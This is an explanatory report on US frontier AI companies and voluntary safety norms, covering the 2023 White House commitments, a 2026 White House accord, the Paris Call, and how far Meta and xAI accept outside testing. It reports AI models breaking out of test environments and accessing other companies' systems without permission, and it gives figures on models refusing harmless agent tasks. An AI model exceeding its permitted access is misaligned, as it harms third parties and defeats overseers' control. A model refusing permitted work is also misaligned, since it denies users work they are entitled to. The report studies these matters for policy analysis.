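# When a domestic AI company rejects voluntary safety norms: which pressures remain and how well they work

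## The voluntary norms and what is meant to enforce them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which develops Grok and was bought by SpaceX in February 2026. Congress has passed no law on how they must check a new model for danger before releasing it, though some legislatures, including California's, have begun to impose such duties. Most of what these companies do about safety therefore rests on voluntary safety norms, which are practices that companies promise or that others expect of them, but that no law requires.

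A developer that follows the norms does four things. It tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack. It publishes a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It lets people outside the company test the model. And it reports incidents, cases where a model did harm or did something nobody had authorised. For example, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

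Most safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous. The company tests whether a model has reached a threshold and promises certain safeguards if it has. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to apply safeguards to a model that reaches "Critical" even during development. Frameworks differ enough that an outsider learns little from knowing that a company has one without reading it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that METR found. All twelve describe safeguards on release and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to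 testing hard enough to bring out everything the model can do. xAI's framework sets thresholds but includes neither halting conditions nor that commitment on testing.

### The promises from 2023 to mid-2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the first set of voluntary commitments at the Biden White House (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies followed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The signers promised red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find the worst it will do, by both their own staff and outsiders. The agreed text, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), limited commitments about particular models to those more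 powerful overall than anything then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also wrote that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. This promise is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, METR could find frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

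Unlike the other norms in the list, the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is tied to a law, the EU's AI Act. It gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, but signing is optional. Among other things, a signer must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

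The American government tests frontier models, by agreement with their developers, through CAISI, a Commerce Department centre (renamed CAISSI by autumn 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models by June 2026. Meta was not, and the Trump administration was pressing it to join. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the New York Times's description of Meta as the lone holdout among the major American developers.

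### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump published the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

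The signers promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out nearly in full:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
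2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it turns up.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and acknowledged that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

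The clause about hacking followed recent disclosures by three of the six signers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, of incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord is a reasonable answer to that kind of failure, in which a company's own checks miss something and nobody senior hears about it. It would do less to restrain a company that knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway. As webindia123 reports it, the text sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and the auditor reports to the board, with no stated duty to publish.

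There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. This omission matters because the commission pursues companies for deceiving the public, and a broken safety promise might count as deception.

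The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, and they agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The wording for the board committee is softer. Each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

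Semafor's report of the meeting, excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that it "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems right, within limits, because an outsider can now ask on 1 January whether a given company has an auditor, and it would be awkward for the company to have no answer. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The controls must cover "critical areas", but that phrase still lacked a full definition after the meeting, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*. The minimum standards are also internal. A company could therefore meet every deadline with a narrow audit of modest standards.

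### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the accord, President Macron of France hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, at a meeting that produced a second declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first-day signatories, including six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society groups also signed.

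The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so the lists of signers differ between copies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer listed Sakana AI, without explanation. The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the host's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification". Anyone holding a signer to the text should note which copy they are quoting.

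The Call has three parts. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role. They also commit to sharing information about serious incidents, with governments offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The developers' firmest promise, in the middle part, is to build mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use, with no escape clause. The commitment on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices", which a company with poor practices could read as permission to keep them. The signers also recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring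 whether a new mechanism would help. They promise to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. As long as Washington sets no such standards, an American signer has little to comply with at home under that clause.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

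### Who has accepted what

Set side by side, four of these promises give a patchier picture than the signing ceremonies do.

| Company | White House, first signers (July 2023) | Safety framework published (by December 2025) | September accord (2026) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
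| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |

A holdout is a company that refuses a voluntary norm most of its peers have accepted. The term only makes sense for a named norm, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have a yes in every column. Meta, for example, was a holdout on CAISI's tests in June 2026 but a founding signer of the accord three months later. A defector is a company that breaks or leaves a norm it previously kept. A developer that had sent its models to CAISI for two years and then stopped would be a defector.

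### How the promises are supposed to hold

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) records two remarks Trump made on the day of the signing about how the accord would be enforced. If something goes wrong, he said, "their companies are at stake", and the companies will be "policing each other". Spelled out, the idea is that a company makes a public promise, and if it breaks that promise, people outside can see the breach. They criticise the company, which then loses customers, staff or political goodwill. A company that expects this keeps its word, so punishment is rare when the system works.

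Enforcement can fail at any step. The promise may be so loose that no conduct would breach it. xAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which makes it hard to show a breach. A breach may also stay hidden, which is the accord's main weakness if only the board sees the auditors' findings.

Criticism can fail too. Rival developers are the outsiders best able to recognise a bad safety practice, but three of the six signers have disclosed incidents of their own, so each developer has some reason to go easy on the others. Independent groups have no such reason, but a company loses no sales when CeSIA criticises it. Even strong criticism may not hurt a company if its customers care more about price and performance, or if the officials whose goodwill is at stake don't object to the practice.

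A company that rejects voluntary norms has made no promise to breach, so its critics must first persuade people that it ought to have made one. Some of these companies will still care what those people think. To influence the rest, an outside party must be able to give or withhold something they value enough to change their conduct. This report covers domestic companies, meaning those under the jurisdiction of the government concerned, mainly that of the United States. It therefore leaves out export controls and other foreign policy tools, which governments made for companies beyond the reach of their own courts and contracts.

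Five groups might still apply pressure. Government buyers can make a safety practice a condition of a contract, or buy from another developer. Gatekeepers, meaning the cloud companies and app stores a developer needs to reach its customers, can suspend a developer that breaks their terms. Insurers can charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover certain losses. Investors can withhold capital, or use their votes and their access to management to ask for changes. Employees can object, refuse particular work, or leave for a competitor. How much any of these groups can do depends heavily on whether the developer can find another supplier, buyer, insurer or investor when one refuses it.

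## Establishing what a company has refused, and why

Before a government buyer, an insurer or anyone else puts pressure on a company, they need to know exactly what it refused. Press coverage rarely settles this, because journalists may use "holdout" for a company that rejected a text in public and also for one that is still negotiating. Four checks sort out most cases:

1. Name the norm, down to the document and its version. OpenAI and Anthropic made their testing agreements with CAISI in 2024, for example, but have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anyone relying on the 2024 terms would be checking the wrong promise.
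2. Find out whether the company signed, from the list of signatories or from the company itself. Attendance is not enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both went to the White House lunch where executives agreed the September accord, but neither company signed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.
3. Compare the company's conduct with what the norm asks, whether or not it signed. The evidence includes published test reports, statements from outside testers, disclosures of incidents and accounts from staff.
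4. Write down the company's reason in its own words, with the speaker and the date. Keep this apart from the motives that officials, rivals or former employees attribute to the company.

The comparison with conduct takes the most work. For Meta and xAI, it also changes the picture most.

### Meta

Meta's refusal of the EU's Code of Practice is easy to document because the Code's text is public and Meta openly stated its refusal and its reasons. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta "won't be signing it". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and predicted that this "over-reach" would throttle frontier AI in Europe, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

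In July 2026 Meta published a summary of the data it had used to train its image generator, which AIAL's *Muse Image* (2026) graded for transparency and usefulness. The AI Act requires such summaries from signers and non-signers of the Code alike, so the summary is evidence only that Meta was responding to the law, not that it was following the Code it had refused. To tell whether a company follows a voluntary norm, one has to look at the parts of the norm that go beyond legal requirements.

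The record on American government testing is much less clear. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for review, according to four people who spoke to the New York Times. Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Meta did not reject them, and told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon (*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026).

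It is not publicly known whether Meta then signed, so its position on this norm is best recorded as unresolved. By early December, no report had emerged of a signature or a refusal. A spokesperson confirmed that the White House had invited Meta to talks on voluntary testing on 4 August, according to Dunya News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026), and Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) listed Meta among the attendees. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* counted Meta among the companies taking part in the new review process. That could mean that Meta now hands over its models, or only that it has read the draft. The White House kept the framework private, so outsiders can't tell which, or check what participants have agreed to do.

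More evidence is available about Meta's own testing. In April 2026, Meta updated its safety framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* and promised to publish safety reports. On 9 July it published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta had tested the model for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity risks and loss of control. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the framework's "high risk" threshold in the first two of these three areas. It released the model after adding safeguards that, in its judgement, reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

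Some of Meta's results are better than those of companies that had signed with CAISI. In one test, attempts to get help with cyber misuse succeeded 2.8% of the time with Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 31.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 39.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meta ran these comparisons itself, which is a reason for caution, but it also brought in outsiders. The security company Irregular tested the first Muse Spark model for hacking ability and described the work, in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, as part of a new collaboration with Meta.

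On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it had gained unintended access to the internet after a misconfiguration, according to reporting by The Information cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). In Meta's July report, the same model had solved only 0.5% of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. The low score evidently did not guarantee that the model would stay out of other people's systems. Meta deserves some credit for disclosing the breach, but the episode is still a reason to want more than a company's own report, however thorough.

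Meta's position changed again in September, at least on paper. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Mark Zuckerberg had come up with the accord. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft round before the White House lunch. According to Stan, five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar account, and two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

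Within three months, Meta went from lone holdout on one norm to chief author of another. The change is less surprising given Zuckerberg's dealings with Trump. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May Zuckerberg helped talk Trump out of an order setting up government tests of advanced models. In August the two men discussed a proposed industry-funded body that would test models before wide release. *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* (The Next Web, 2026) relays two accounts of that conversation. One official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg asked only for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach.

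Meta may be willing to do safety work it controls but unwilling to give anyone else a say over when it releases a model. This interpretation fits most of the evidence. The accord calls for auditors and committees but leaves the release decision with the company. The interpretation fits CAISI's tests less well, since those are voluntary too and Meta said it hoped to join. Still, it gives an insurer or a government buyer a better idea of which requests Meta will resist than a count of Meta's signatures would.

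### xAI

xAI has signed more than Meta has. It joined the Seoul commitments and signed the EU Code's chapter on safety and security, though not the chapters on transparency and copyright. In May 2026 it agreed to let CAISI test its models, alongside Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. And Elon Musk signed the September accord. Someone who checked only signatures would take xAI for a cooperative developer with reservations about European rules on copyright and transparency.

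Former employees gave The Verge a very different account. "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," one said in an interview relayed by The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This person said Musk deliberately pushed to make the model less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Another said many people at xAI had grown disillusioned with its lack of safety standards.

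Both people who gave these accounts spoke anonymously, and people who leave a company unhappy may exaggerate. They were describing xAI around the time SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it may have changed since. But their accounts fit the public record, including the loose wording of xAI's framework and the sexualised images of children that Grok had generated. That is enough to doubt that xAI does what it has signed up to, though it doesn't prove that nobody there works on safety.

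Musk replies that safety is everyone's job. This is reasonable in principle, because a separate safety department can be powerless, and engineers may take less care if they think somebody else is checking. But a company organised this way should still be able to name the person who runs the tests for dangerous capabilities and the person who can stop a release. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether anyone is responsible for safety.

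The accord will soon test this, because SpaceX has agreed to form by 31 December 2026 an internal team that checks its monitoring, although Musk's reply treats that kind of dedicated team as unnecessary. In January 2027, an outsider can ask who is on the team, whom they report to and whether they have ever delayed a release.

xAI's record also shows why support for a voluntary norm says little about support for a binding one. About two weeks after the CAISI agreement, Musk was among those who persuaded the White House to shelve the May executive order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. OpenAI supported the order. There is nothing dishonest about Musk's combination of positions, since a person can think tests are useful and still not want the government to run them by decree. But a buyer or investor who takes the CAISI agreement as a sign that xAI welcomes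 oversight will have misread it.

### How much one missing signature proves

Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it had agreed to CAISI testing four months earlier and signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Google did not sign the Paris Call, but it signed the accord and the EU Code and has an agreement with CAISI. One missing signature is not a good reason to treat either company as hostile to safety norms. An insurer that charged extra for each gap in the previous section's table of promises would charge every company more except Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which disclosed this summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

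Sorting the record by practice works better. Outside testing, for instance, appears in the CAISI agreements, the accord and the Paris Call. A company that avoided it in all three, and published no outside tests of its own, would be refusing the practice, while one that skipped only one of the three may have disliked the wording or the host. The distinction matters to whoever plans a response, because a better draft might win over a company that objects to one text but will do little to persuade one that doesn't want outsiders testing its models.

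### The case for refusing

Meta and xAI make some of the arguments for refusing, and officials and smaller developers make others. The arguments vary a good deal in strength.

Legal uncertainty deserves more sympathy than it usually gets as a reason for refusing. A court or regulator may later read a company's vague promise strictly. Disclosure can also create legal risk. After OpenAI disclosed that its system had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents and wrote that it may have broken consumer protection laws, Dunya News reported. A cautious lawyer could conclude that promising and disclosing less is safer. Kaplan's version of the argument would be stronger if Meta pointed to a clause that competent lawyers read in opposite ways, or to a signer that got into trouble over an honest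 interpretation. Defenders of the EU Code answer that signing makes a company's position more certain, because signers can expect regulators to treat them as compliant while others face more inspections. Both sides may be right, since a company can be confident of gentler treatment and still be unsure what it has promised.

Anyone can check the complaint that a code exceeds the statute by listing the duties that appear only in the code. Kaplan named none in the remarks that Kroet quotes, though the duty to define measurable risk tiers is a plausible candidate. One reply is that a code has to be more specific than the law to help anyone show compliance, and that a company can decline the code and show compliance another way. That seems mostly right to the extent that the alternative is a real option, which depends on how regulators treat companies that choose it. In any case, the complaint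 can't justify refusing the American norms, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier testing for them to exceed.

The censorship argument has support beyond xAI. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The best evidence for the argument is that some safeguards block many harmless requests. In Meta's July tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 37.5% of a set of harmless tasks for AI agents, GPT-5.5 refused 21.6% and Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5%. Users have good reason to find that annoying, but it shows that the models are badly calibrated, not that a government is suppressing opinions. CAISI tests for help with cyberattacks and with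 biological and chemical weapons, and its core work stayed much the same after the renaming. Someone could oppose every restriction on what Grok may say about politics and still let CAISI test whether Grok helps people make nerve agents.

Smaller developers can make the strongest case that codes favour incumbents. When the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic called for heavier oversight, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that their companies already have the lawyers and security teams it would require. Smaller labs were also unhappy that the White House kept its testing framework private, according to Nolan. It is hard for them to prepare for tests whose contents only their larger competitors know.

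Another worry is who writes and runs the rules. The proposal for an industry-funded reviewer is modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and has representatives of its member firms on its board. The head of one of the largest developers wrote the first draft of the accord. To support the argument, a critic would need figures comparing compliance costs for small and large developers, or examples of developers that left the market because of a code. Supporters reply that their proposals cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most small developers would not be covered. Whatever its merits for a startup, the argument seems odd coming from Meta or SpaceX, which can afford the lawyers they need.

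Another objection is that these norms may not make anyone safer, and the summer's breaches give it some support. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with government testers since 2024, and Meta had no known agreement, yet all three had models break into other companies' systems during testing. Three companies are too few for a proper comparison, and nobody knows how many other problems the government's tests caught, but the breaches don't show that signing helped. Critics, including The Next Web, answer that an outside reviewer would exist to catch this kind of risk. That is only partly convincing, because the breaches happened during testing. A reviewer who received the finished model shortly before its release could be too late to prevent them, unless the review also covered how the company isolates its test environments. A record of dangerous flaws that government testers found and developers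 had missed would settle the matter, but the framework is secret, so the public has no good way to judge it.

Zuckerberg also argues that a norm can create risks. In an August essay he wrote that a policy which delayed a release by as little as a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" in the race with China. The voluntary review window in Trump's June order is about a month, so the objection applies to real policy. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, makes a similar complaint about a "DMV for AI", in which models wait for a test as drivers do for a licence. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Their example shows that safety rules need not ruin an industry, but a month's delay could still do harm in a close race. To support his claim, Zuckerberg would need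 to estimate how much of its lead America would lose in a month and what a review would prevent in that time. The Next Web noted that no public analysis compares the two.

A company's reason for refusing affects what an outside party should try first. Clearer drafting or a promise of confidentiality could resolve a legal concern, and published results might persuade a company that doubts the tests. Neither will persuade a company whose leader thinks the norms are censorship. The stated reason may also not be the real one. An easy way to find out is to offer to fix the stated problem and see whether the company then signs.

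The table separates three patterns. Meta's position on CAISI testing belongs to none of them until a signature or a refusal comes to light.

| Pattern | How to recognise it | Example | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rejection | The company publicly declines a named text and gives a reason | Meta and the EU Code | Whether it follows the same practices anyway |
| Partial signing | The company accepts some parts of a text and leaves out others | xAI and the EU Code | Which practices the missing parts cover |
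| Signing without practice | The company signs, but evidence suggests it does not do what it promised | xAI's safety commitments, if its former employees are right | Who runs the tests, and who can stop a release |

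## Judging whether reputation can still move the company

Whatever reason a company gives for refusing a norm, it has to live with what the refusal costs. If people outside react strongly enough, complying becomes the cheaper choice. A company will keep refusing while

C > Σ pᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Lᵢ

C is the cost of complying over a period such as a year. It includes outside testers' fees, sales lost when a test delays a release, and whatever the company's leaders would pay to keep control of the decision. The right-hand side adds up the losses that customers, government buyers, employees and others could cause. For each party i, Lᵢ is the loss it can impose, pᵢ is the chance that it does so, and sᵢ is the share of the loss that a substitute, such as another buyer or supplier, offsets. If a customer worth $10 million a year leaves and another buyer takes up $8 million of that, s is 0.8 and the net loss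 is $2 million.

Reputational losses are those that people impose because they think worse of the company, without a contract or rule requiring them to. If these losses alone exceed C, criticism may be enough to move the company. Otherwise, someone has to impose further losses.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, developers A and B both refuse the same outside test, which would cost each of them $40 million a year. A's customers dislike the refusal, but B's customers like it because they want a model with fewer restrictions and expect a company that refuses tests to sell them one.

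| Party | Chance it acts (p) | Share replaced (s) | Loss if it acts (L), $ million | Expected loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's customers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 24 |
| B's customers | 0.5 | 0 | −50 | −25 |
| Government buyer (same for A and B) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 |
| Employees (same for A and B) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30 | 6 |

A expects to lose $45 million by refusing (24 + 15 + 6), so it should give way, but the margin is thin. Suppose everyone stays as angry with A as before, but A finds other customers for most of what the government used to buy, raising s for the government from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected loss from the government falls from $15 million to $3 million, which brings the total down to $33 million, and A would now refuse.

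B's customers have a negative L because the refusal brings in business. B's total is −4, so refusing makes B money even before counting the $40 million it saves. B would still refuse if the test were free. To change its decision, the government and the employees would together have to threaten more than $65 million in expected losses, compared with $21 million now. Publicity could even backfire if it helped more people who want an unrestricted model find one.

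Any estimates will be rough, but going through the terms helps an outsider decide what to find out. A company that advertises its refusal probably expects to gain from it, which is a clue to the sign of L. The time the company took to replace its last large customer helps estimate s. C is hardest to estimate when the company's leader objects on principle, because no financial record shows how much the leader values that principle. The sum also leaves out the parties' influence on one another, so it understates the risk to the company when one customer's departure makes others nervous.

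### What reputation did for the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has long relied on reputation to hold companies to a voluntary code. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt even careful firms.

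Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) used share prices to measure this shared reputation. An average accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it.

In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. Once the code was in place, an accident at one company did negligible harm to other companies' share prices, evidently because investors found the code reassuring.

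*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways voluntary industry codes can fail. One is free-riding, in which a company stays out, saves the cost of complying and still benefits from the industry's better reputation. Barnett and King found evidence of this opportunity, since non-members' share prices gained as much protection as members' did. Another is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. The last is moral hazard, in which a company joins and then doesn't do what the code requires.

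In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the code against the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

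That last result kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the code made members worse, but there was no sign that it made them better. Meanwhile the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster than they had before the code existed. One possible explanation is that the code turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, reputation put pressure on those companies while members were shielded from some criticism.

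Later research found that membership reduced accidents but increased pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership made accidents 69.3% less likely, a reduction of 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66. In a separate study of 3,278 plants over the same years, the two economists found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Because companies choose whether to join, in both studies they tried to correct for that choice by predicting membership from facts that should not themselves affect a plant's accidents or pollution.

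The two findings can both be true. An accident damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a gradual release of chemicals may do neither. If that explains the difference, concern for reputation should most affect an AI developer's precautions against failures that would be public and expensive for the developer, and least affect routine precautions that outsiders can't see.

An obvious remedy is to have outsiders check. Responsible Care required third-party certification from 2005, and two studies covering 1996 to 2010 looked for an effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents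 at 1,136 facilities. Such studies can miss a small effect, but their results should lower expectations of the September accord, which also relies on outside auditors.

Auditors may need the backing of someone who can punish a bad result. The Tuck School of Business paper *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* sets out conditions that successful programmes tend to meet, including impartial checks and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The American nuclear industry met both conditions. Its self-regulatory institute operated under the threat of intervention by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox recount that the institute once gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

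Unlike chemical companies, frontier AI developers are few, and many people know which one makes Grok. A developer that rejects safety norms therefore bears more of the reputational damage it causes, and criticism should hurt it more. But the other developers then suffer less from its behaviour and have less reason to do anything about it.

### What the scores for AI companies measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), carried out the most detailed check of the 2023 promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside red-teamers or runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each of the sixteen signers (the original fifteen plus Apple, which joined in July 2024) had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each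 indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed 75.6% of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files of numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this, but every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market the models.

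A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep some security measures private. The scoring could also be generous. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

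The first seven signers averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments better. That would be the reverse of Responsible Care, which the dirtier companies joined. It also means that high scores don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The study had no group of non-signers from which to estimate what the signers would have done without promising.

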